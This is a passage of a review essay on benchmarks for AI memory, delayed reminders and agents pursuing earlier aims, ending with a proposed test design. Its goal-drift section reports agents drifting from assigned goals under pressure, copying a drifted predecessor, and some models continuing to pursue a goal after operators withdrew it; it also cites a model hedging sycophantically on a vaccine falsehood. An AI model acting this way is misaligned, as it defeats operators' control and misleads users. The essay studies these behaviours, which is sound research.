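| Simplified Letta | 75.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% | 62.3% |

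The paper attributes the low scores of both A-Mem and Mem0 to failed searches. That explanation fits A-Mem, which found the early remark in only a third of the clean object scenarios, but it fits Mem0 less well. Mem0 gave nearly as many reminders as the model given the whole conversation, and about 70% of its shortfall came from unnecessary reminders. Perhaps its search found the remark about the trunk but missed the later one about the driver, much as other systems return an old fact without its update.

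Letta is the successor to MemGPT, and the simplified version here keeps a notepad of up to 2,000 characters that the model always sees. As each message arrives, a language model decides whether to add anything to the notepad. The 4:45 toast was on it, so the model told the user, without searching, that ten minutes were left. In the clean deadline scenarios, the notepad contained the needed fact 93% of the time. But 2,000 characters is a lot of space for a conversation of 2,500 tokens. After a year of chats, the software would have to leave almost everything off the notepad. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it even at 40,000 tokens.

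Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall*, explain why search gets worse at this as memories pile up. Suppose an assistant speaks up whenever its best match passes some threshold. If it has N unrelated memories and should give a false alarm at most a fraction α of the time, each memory may pass the threshold by accident with a probability of only

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

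To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the chance of a false alarm from each memory must be 0.64% with eight memories and 0.0025% with 2,048. A threshold strict enough for the larger store will also block many memories that matter. When Chen and Wang replayed LongMemEval histories, thresholds that gave 5% false alarms with eight memories gave between 84% and 100% with 2,048. On TriggerBench, with false alarms limited, similarity methods found at most 9% of the needed remarks.

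They also prove an upper limit for any method, including a language model that reads every memory. The proof assumes that the memories are independent and, in its simplest form, that each is equally likely to be the relevant one. In real conversations, recent remarks tend to matter more, which makes the problem easier than the proof assumes.

### Interrupted work and competing requests

The TriggerBench scenarios about suspended tasks come closest to testing whether an agent keeps track of an unfinished aim. In one, the user is writing a colleague's performance review and has finished the section on strengths, with areas for improvement next. Then a cousin sends a math problem, and the user says they will get back to the review after helping. When the user reports that the cousin has understood and is going to bed, the assistant should suggest returning to the review.

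GPT-4.1 did this 96.4% of the time with a clean trigger and 23.2% of the time when the user added another request. The 23.2% figure fell to zero with 40,000 tokens of conversation. In the review scenario, however, the user also asks for a template for a different report that they need for a meeting the next day. An assistant that only helps with the template may have forgotten Alice, or may reasonably have decided that the user had moved on. These scenarios also have no version in which the assistant should stay silent, so they can't identify a model that always tells people to get back to work.

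In another experiment, the Qwen3 reasoning model had to solve a competition math problem between the early remark and the trigger. It gave about 76% of the reminders after short solutions of about 3,000 tokens, but only about 40% after the longest solutions, which ran to about 50,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reminder rate measures a model's spare reasoning capacity. They point out that, among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave 47.1% of reminders after correct solutions and 37.8% after wrong ones. They call this difference statistically robust, but with 272 correct and 143 wrong solutions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 19 percentage points.

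Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, studied competing work within a single prompt. Each prompt contained a formatting instruction, such as a ban on commas, followed by an extra task, such as a trivia question or some arithmetic. Without the extra task, three models followed the instructions 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal reports that the extra task reduced this by 2% to 21% in the abstract, and by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points in the detailed results. Compliance fell least for bans and most for instructions about how to end the reply, where it dropped by up to 50 points, although each type of instruction had only six test items.

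Some of this forgetting looks more like a misunderstanding. One prompt was to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finishes with "Peace!" and no words after it, and "additionally" to summarize a news article. The model o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker counted this as a failure, although the instruction about the ending applied to the song.

Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal put the instruction under a capitalized heading and added a reminder at the end. These prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do, and the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

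### A simulated week

Liu and Gabriel turned Virtual Week into text for PM-Bench (July 2026). An agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities, and may also choose actions from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. At one breakfast, the menu includes taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug, but only the antibiotic is due. The form becomes due when it appears on an appointment portal, and the agent can find that out only by checking the portal.

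The score is an F1 over the whole week:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent chose, FP is the number of actions it chose that were not due, and FN is the number of due actions it missed. If three actions are due, an agent that chooses two of them and nothing else scores 4/5, or 0.80. An agent that chooses all three plus three decoys scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Eight models each attempted the week in eight set-ups. In some the model worked alone, in some it kept a to-do list, and in some it received regular nudges to check for news. In others, a coordinator directed a team of specialized agents. The best set-up, in which the agent could switch the nudges on or off, averaged 65.1% across the eight models. The abstract wrongly attributes this figure to GPT-5.4, which scored 79.1% with that set-up. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help.

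The ranking of set-ups could easily change, because each model went through the same week only once per set-up. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 42.0% alone and 71.9% with optional nudges, far above its score with any other set-up. Without that model, the to-do list would have ranked first, with 65.0% against 64.1% for optional nudges.

Tasks that depended on hidden information were the hardest. With optional nudges, the models completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required checking something else, such as email. Only 15 tasks depended on these other sources, so an agent that missed all of them and did everything else perfectly would still score about 90%. Other errors therefore lowered scores more. No set-up completed more than half of the tasks left over from an earlier day, or more than half of those that had changed.

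Checking more often didn't solve the problem. The eight models took a total of 489 wrong actions when they were nudged every 30 minutes, compared with 178 when nudges were optional. The teams checked for news 1,661 times and gathered plenty of information, but they then chose the wrong actions and scored only 45.2%.

PM-Bench makes prospective memory easier by describing the available actions in a menu at every step, so the agent never has to recall a task such as "take antibiotic at breakfast" by itself. The test mostly measures whether the agent can tell when a task is due. In daily life, people usually have to remember the task without such a menu.

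### Separating noticing from acting

Later systems scored higher by keeping intentions separate from other memories. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes a system that stores each intention as a record with a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). At each step, the software adds new intentions, updates existing ones, selects the records that might be due, and passes those to the language model to judge.

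This raised DeepSeek-Chat's PM-Bench score from 67.7% to 82.9%. The plain model missed four of the seven tasks left over from an earlier day, while the new system missed none. All six ordinary memory systems in the comparison scored below the plain model, between 46.5% and 58.3%. Ordinary systems retrieve memories that resemble the current scene, even if the tasks in them aren't due. But the new system's records have nearly the same fields as PM-Bench's task definitions, so it might do less well on a less orderly week.

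Bei and colleagues (November 2026) separate the stages more fully. Their system, Pro-Memory, treats an intention as pending, ready, or acted on, and an intention doesn't automatically move from one state to the next. For each intention it examines, the system decides whether to act, wait, look for missing information, or drop the intention because it has been fulfilled or withdrawn. A later step decides whether to carry out the proposed action alongside whatever else the agent is doing.

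In one PM-Bench task, the user plans to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancels the plan. Pro-Memory waited and then dropped the plan. A-Mem suggested the call too early, when something related came up, and suggested it again after the user cancelled.

The table shows PM-Bench scores for five models. RWM is a rival system in which a second agent watches the first and sends it reminders.

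| Model | No memory system | Plain search | RWM | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 66.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 47.9% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 52.0% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 55.4% | 72.2% | 70.7% |

For the two Claude models, Pro-Memory also learned from the benchmark's feedback after each simulated day. The competing systems did not receive this feedback. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory's average lead over the strongest competing system was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 points without it.

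Plain search helped every model here, but it hurt DeepSeek-Chat in Zhao and Wu's test. The effect of ordinary memory on this benchmark seems to depend a lot on the model and on how researchers connect the memory to it.

Switching off the part of Pro-Memory that keeps intentions from one event to the next lowered the two Claude models' scores by only about two points, probably because the acting model could still read the earlier steps. Haiku's score fell much more, by 8.5 points, and its false alarms more than doubled when the system read the most recent events before acting instead of the original evidence for the intention. On this benchmark, judging when to act on an intention seems to be harder than remembering it.

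### Forgetting or holding back?

A model may be able to recall the cello but leave it out to avoid an annoying reminder. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 260 of their tasks by telling GPT-4o to be "hyper-vigilant" and not to worry about being annoying. Its reminder rate rose from 60% to 88% on clean triggers and from 19% to 65% with a competing request. The judge accepts only the relevant reminder, so GPT-4o must have been able to make the connection in many of the cases where it had originally given no reminder.

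The same instruction also reduced correct silence from 88.3% to 53.3%. Psychologists have a measure, d′, that separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the willingness to speak:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For GPT-4o on clean triggers, d′ was about 1.4 before the instruction and 1.3 after it. The calculation is rough because the reminders and the silences come from partly different kinds of scenarios. But it suggests that GPT-4o became more likely to speak and no better at distinguishing cases that needed a reminder from those that didn't.

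In another experiment, the user mentioned where an object was, then asked the assistant to speak up if they later seemed ready to leave without remembering it. In the object scenarios, this request raised the share of needed reminders that GPT-4.1 gave from 57.4% to 100%, while the share of cases in which it correctly stayed silent fell only from 82.4% to 73.2%. This was a far better tradeoff than GPT-4o's under the vigilant instruction. The request may have removed doubt about whether the user wanted a reminder. It may also have made the remark about the object stand out, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret the result. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

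Doubt and politeness don't explain every missed reminder. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 gave 80.6% of user-requested reminders in the object scenarios but only 58.0% in the deadline scenarios. A model has little reason to withhold a reminder that the user requested, so most of the missed ones look like failures to recognize the right moment.

Judge error is even less likely to explain GPT-4o's gap of nearly 60 points at 100,000 tokens. The judge's verdicts matched one human annotator's on 94.2% of 104 replies and another's on 93.3%. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but even a 10% error rate could not produce a gap that large.

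At least in long conversations, models like GPT-4o can therefore recall an intention but fail to act on it later. In short conversations, a good part of the gap between recall and action arises because models hold back reminders. GPT-5.2 nearly closed the gap on clean triggers but gave many unnecessary reminders. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at recognizing when a reminder is needed.

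### Reminders that nobody wants

A wrong reminder usually does more harm than a wrong answer. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal memories, notes that someone who asked a question can ignore a poor answer and ask again. An unwanted reminder interrupts a conversation that was going well, and other people may overhear it. After enough interruptions, users switch the feature off. Chen and Wang had one person and two language models label 240 false alarms from their own tests. In each group labeled after a translation fix, at most 12% were useful by majority vote.

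TriggerBench has no real users who could say whether they wanted the reminder, and its assistant can speak only when the user sends a message. Other 2026 projects let the assistant speak without waiting for a message. *User as Code* proposes a benchmark in which a change in the stored information should set off an alert. In *MemoProAgent* (2026), the system watches video from the user's point of view and may speak at any time, but should do so only when its memories of the user give it a reason. *ProMemAgent* (2026) uses sensor data to spot moments when the user could finally act on an intention they never stated as a request.

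In all of these tests, the intention belongs to the user or comes from an instruction. The taxi passenger wants the cello back, and PM-Bench gives the agent its tasks in the day's agenda or a later message. Pro-Memory can store a new intention only if it can cite a supporting instruction or user need. Even the systems that choose when to speak have been set up to look for opportunities to do so.

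## Why these scores cannot show an agent pursuing an earlier aim

Delayed-intention tests give limited evidence about whether an agent would take up an earlier aim by itself, because their instructions specify what to do later or what to watch for. Question-and-answer benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval give even less, because their format only requires the agent to answer the questions it is given. Better questions or stricter marking wouldn't change that.

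### Two assistants with the same score

Imagine two assistants with the same memory system and the same language model. One, Responder, acts only when someone asks it to. The other, Resumer, does the same when asked, but whenever it is free to choose its next action, it also looks for things the user wanted in earlier sessions and works on them. The argument has five steps:

1. In a question-and-answer item, the question supplies the aim, which is to answer it correctly.
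2. The assistant can do only one thing, which is to reply, and the item then ends.
3. Responder and Resumer behave differently only when they are free to choose what to do.
4. They therefore give the same answers, apart from the random variation that any system shows between runs.
5. Their expected scores are equal, so a score can't show which of them earned it.

The commuter travels 45 minutes each way and said in March that they wanted to move closer to the office before the summer. The test question, dated in May, is "How long is my commute to work?" Responder searches its store, finds the remark about the journey and answers "45 minutes each way." Resumer runs the same search with the same model and gives the same answer. Left to itself, Resumer would have looked for flats in April, but it could not, because the researchers wrote every session before the test began.

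Resumer might add to its answer, "You wanted to move closer to the office before summer. Shall I look for flats?" An automatic judge would probably accept the longer answer, so the scores would still be equal, but the extra words would lower Resumer's token F1.

Asking about an aim doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues it from one that only remembers it, because both can answer. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) stores users' goals as one of three kinds of memory and uses them in questions such as whether the user's spending has gone over a budget. An assistant that would have warned the user weeks earlier scores no higher for it.

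Bayes' rule makes the same point in terms of evidence:

P(Resumer | score) / P(Responder | score) = [P(score | Resumer) / P(score | Responder)] × prior odds

The two assistants are equally likely to get any given score, so the fraction in square brackets is 1. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that an assistant was a Resumer should still think the chance is 10% after seeing it score 95%.

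If companies that build good memory also tend to build agents that take initiative, a high score is weak indirect evidence of initiative. But someone would have to establish that tendency separately.

### Tests that allow some freedom

The argument fails when an assistant can choose what to bring up. In MemGPT's conversation-opening task, Resumer might mention flats and Responder might just say hello. But the scoring gave no extra credit for mentioning an aim, so a mention of tea could score as high as a mention of law school. The workers' ratings in Multi-Session Chat covered any earlier topic, and the goal items in *Locomo-Plus* require only that the reply reflect the goal.

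TriggerBench and PM-Bench give the agent more freedom by letting it choose when to act, but they too supply the aim. Responder follows standing instructions, so it would remind the user about the cello as readily as Resumer would.

### Why designers chose questions

Benchmarks use known answers mainly because they make marking easier and, as Wu and colleagues argued, scores more precise. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found that free behavior is much harder to mark. In *Read and Ignore*, they let agents work freely in folders of public-service records and had practitioners with doctorates rate the substance of what the agents wrote. Agreement between two people rating the same run was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Partly for this reason, Kozachek and Srivastava decided to check the agents' files against facts in the records instead, so their study of free behavior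 also relied on known answers.

They also point out that in a live workplace, where colleagues send messages and deadlines change, an observer can't tell an agent that sets its own direction from one that reacts to events. They therefore used folders that only the agent changed. A question-and-answer test doesn't have this ambiguity, because everything the agent does is a reaction to the question.

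The benchmarks' purpose also influenced their design. *From Recall to Forgetting*, like Wu and colleagues' work, was meant to reflect realistic use of a personal assistant. People usually come to a personal assistant with a request, so it makes sense to check whether the assistant knows enough about them to meet it. Merin and colleagues cite an argument that memory tests should measure how well memory helps complete tasks. They built Momento on that idea, though its tasks still begin with a present request.

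### Objections

The two-assistant argument applies to people who see a high score and conclude that the assistant will continue their projects. It is not a criticism of LoCoMo and LongMemEval as tests of recall, since neither claimed to measure aims.

An agent can't pursue an aim it has lost, but one that recalls only 60% of what users say may still be able to pursue more than 60% of their aims. Recall would set this limit if the agent had to find each aim in the same store by the same kind of search, but many agents keep their aims in notes that are always in their context. One prompt in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives the agent a private notepad and lists "Goals and Plans" first among the things to record there. An agent with such a notepad could read "find a flat near the office" at the start of each session even if it failed every question about the user's commute.

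Where a ceiling does exist, it may be far above what the agent does, as it was for GPT-4o's reminders in TriggerBench's longest conversations.

Assigned aims are worth testing, and someone selling an agent might say they are the only aims that matter, because customers want agents to do what they were told. Zhu and Cai likewise limit their definition of autonomy to control under delegated authority. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measures whether agents keep working until they reach an explicit count, and reports that high counts remain difficult even for strong commercial agents.

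But agents can also carry over things that nobody assigned. *No Reset* (2026) describes agents that worked through a series of tasks without being reset between them. They saved effort by reusing scripts from earlier tasks, but they also carried unchecked assumptions into later ones. Unfinished aims might carry over in the same way. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes building agents with a drive that persists after a task ends and influences what they do next. It distinguishes these from agents that work for days on one supplied objective.

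The word "spontaneous" is also hard to apply. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent starts choosing its own tasks once the user has been away for 30 minutes. Nobody tells it which task to do, but it follows built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement under a preset policy. The notepad prompt in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* likewise instructs the agent to use its notes to guide its next actions. If such an agent then looks for flats, it is unclear whether it acted spontaneously or followed instructions.

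No sharp line separates pursuing an earlier aim from following an instruction, and removing every instruction wouldn't create one, since training also shapes what a model does by default. Instructions differ in how much they leave to the agent. "Check for new flats whenever we talk" fully specifies the action, while "consult your notes" leaves the agent to decide which note matters and whether to act on it. Researchers can keep a general instruction like the second one fixed and change only the conversation history. If the agent looks for flats only when the history includes the user mentioning a move, that remark accounts for the difference. Repeating the experiment without the instruction would show how much the behavior depends on it.

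### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's departure from the aim it started with, are more relevant here than any question about the past because they measure what agents do about an aim over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

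The drift score compares the share of the budget that the agent spent on suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If an undisturbed agent spends 80% on them and an agent under pressure spends 60%, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions reduced drift in every model.

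A harder version looks a lot like a test for Resumer. The agent's main goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that it had and switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were also worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at choosing new stocks.

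Responder could pass this version too. The researchers set both goals and instructed the agent in the system prompt to switch back, and that prompt stayed in the context window throughout. The experiment ran as one long session and used no memory across sessions.

Arike and colleagues also examined why agents drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their recent behavior, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Copying is a problem for any test of persistence, because an agent that continues last week's work may just be repeating a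 pattern.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. When these models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted, and could see its whole history, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment.

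In another version, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude and Qwen were pursuing an earlier aim that no current instruction called for, but the researchers had assigned that aim and then withdrawn it. A test that measured only persistence would score these two models highest.

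### Asking agents to state their goals

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes five measures of whether an agent stays the same over time. Perrier and Bennett measure continuity with a recall question, such as what ID number the agent received earlier. To measure persistence, they restart the agent in several sessions, from saved memory or the same starting prompt, and ask it each time to describe its identity and current goal.

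Let F_t be its answer in session t, D the number of sessions, and d the distance between two answers, for example in meaning. The persistence score is

P = [1 / (D − 1)] × Σ max(0, 1 − d(F_t, F_{t+1}) / (d_max + ε))

The sum covers each pair of consecutive sessions, d_max is the largest distance between any two answers, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An agent that gives the same answer every time scores 1, so Responder and Resumer would both score 1 if they could state the goal.

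Because the score divides by the largest distance, an agent that rewords the same goal slightly in each session can score close to zero, just like an agent that names a different goal each time.

Perrier and Bennett tested persistence over simulated sessions with different amounts of memory support. The goals came from the prompts that defined the agents. In the first three experiments, the agents' descriptions of themselves moved further from those prompts as the interactions went on. Such descriptions can be informative, since models that stated the wrong goal in the investment simulation also tended to buy the wrong stocks. But those agents were trading throughout, and an agent can describe a goal without ever doing anything.

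*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists goal persistence as one of five requirements for an AI system to count as the same conversational partner over time. The system should keep to its declared objectives across topics and sessions until it completes them or someone explicitly revises them. In the main example, though, a model abandons a standing goal of accuracy by hedging to be agreeable when a user claims that vaccines cause autism. Despite its name, the test is a conceptual framework with no procedure or pass mark, so it has no results to compare.

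Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave each agent an identity file that included a mission, values and a "parent" identity it descended from. The software loaded this file at the start of every new conversation, so the mission persisted across sessions, but the researchers had set it. Agents named their parent in all 48 answers when asked directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from.

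The wording explains part of that gap, since "where you come from" isn't clearly a request for a parent's name. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicit cues raised the number of self-descriptions that included all three key names from none to seven. Even so, the result shows that an agent's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to what it will bring up by itself.

### Agents with nothing to do

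A few researchers have removed the assigned task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In seven of the 18 ten-cycle runs, the agent set itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, devised a new version of an ant-inspired algorithm, wrote a simulation of it and found four bugs in its own code.

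That agent did pursue an earlier aim that no user had assigned. It hardly needed memory for this, because each cycle began with its full message history and a note it had written to itself. The prompt also included an instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore". No run left out the earlier plan, so it is hard to say how much the plan mattered.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with long-term memory and scheduled wake-ups. One agent, sami, collected its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5. The work took many sessions and nobody had assigned the book, but the design gave the agents a reason to earn money, since each had a limited budget and running out counted as death.

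The researchers classed a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. The share of such messages rose steeply after the researchers removed an instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and instead described the agents as artificial life. They acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own tendencies from the effect of this change. The 15-minute rule also doesn't distinguish messages that continue an earlier project from idle chat. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is more skeptical about agents on the same underlying platform, OpenClaw. Those agents could have used scheduled wake-ups and to-do lists to keep working towards a goal, but most of their seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, for example someone restarting a failed job.

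Kozachek and Srivastava found much less initiative than Szeider did. Under open prompts such as "Do what you want.", their agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs they wrote no file and continued until they reached the turn or time limit. When given an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Many of the ten models were small or more than a year old, so current agents may do more. In 32.4% of the open runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one in the software. There was no earlier session, so the study did not test memory, but it suggests that an agent may ignore a user's earlier aim because it does nothing unless told.

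*Finding Is Not Returning, Returning Is Not Reconstructing* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing spontaneous pursuit. In a simulated social network, an agent talked with someone in one thread, five rounds of unrelated activity followed, and the agent then saw ten threads, including the earlier one. The researchers saved this state and ran three tests on separate copies of it. They asked the agent to identify the relevant earlier conversation, let it act freely to see whether it would reply in the earlier thread, and told it to continue the conversation to see whether it remembered the context.

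They also varied whether the agent had a memory of past conversations and whether a notification brought the old thread back to the top. Across six model configurations, the notification made agents much better at picking out the thread, and agents with memory replied to it unprompted more often. Neither consistently improved how well agents continued the conversation. So under controlled conditions, with no instruction to return to that thread, knowing about the past and going back to it did not always go together. But going back does not show that an agent was pursuing an earlier aim, because any reply in the old thread counted, even "nice chatting with you", and the thread was on the screen as a reminder.

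*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (November 2026) proposes a design for agents with lasting personalities. Its future work still includes observing agents without outside tasks to see whether they form goals and keep to them.

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure whether a user mentioning an aim, without assigning it, makes an agent more likely to act on that aim in a later session when the agent is free to choose what to do.

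### What a test would need

Suppose the user says in March that they want to move closer to the office before summer. In May, in a new session, they ask for help tidying a spreadsheet and say nothing about moving. The agent has a tool for finding flats, a way to message the user, and time left after finishing the spreadsheet. A test would compare the agent's behavior in at least four conditions.

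| Earlier sessions | Session in May | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to move | Spreadsheet, then free time | Pursuit of the aim |
| The user wants to move | "What did I say about moving?" | Recall of the aim |
| The same sessions without that remark | Spreadsheet, then free time | What the agent would do anyway |
| The user wants to move, then decides to stay | Spreadsheet, then free time | Whether the agent lets the aim go |

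Researchers have to put the recall question to a separate copy of the agent, as in Wan and colleagues' experiment, because asking about the move would remind the original agent of it. If the copy can't answer, the original agent's failure to look for flats is a memory problem. If the copy can answer, the original agent remembered the move but didn't pursue it.

The history without the remark is needed because some agents may search for flats, or anything else, whenever they have the tools. *PAST-Bench* (2026) uses a related control, running the same agent on the same tasks with and without access to what it kept from earlier sessions. This control shows whether the stored history matters, but only removing the one remark can show that the aim made the difference.

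The measure of pursuit is then the difference between how often the agent looks for flats, or offers to, with the remark and without it. If it does so in 24 of 200 cases with the remark and 8 of 200 without it, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. A few hundred separate histories would therefore be enough to detect even weak pursuit. Asking some copies of the agent outright to find a flat would also help, by confirming that they can do it.

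Researchers would have to publish the standing instructions and report whether the aim was in notes the agent could always see. They could also vary who formed the aim, including some that the agent itself had proposed. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of people, participants returned after two weeks to recall their goals and report, separately, what they had done about them. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals a language model had written. Agents might not show a similar difference.

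Testing whether an agent drops an abandoned aim matters as much as testing whether it pursues a current one. When Bei and colleagues stopped their system from retiring intentions it had already acted on, false alarms rose with both Claude models they tested. An agent that never dropped an aim would get full marks for pursuit, even if it kept sending flat listings to someone who had just renewed their lease. Benchmarks therefore need to report the share of abandoned aims that an agent still pursues, separately from the share of current aims it pursues.
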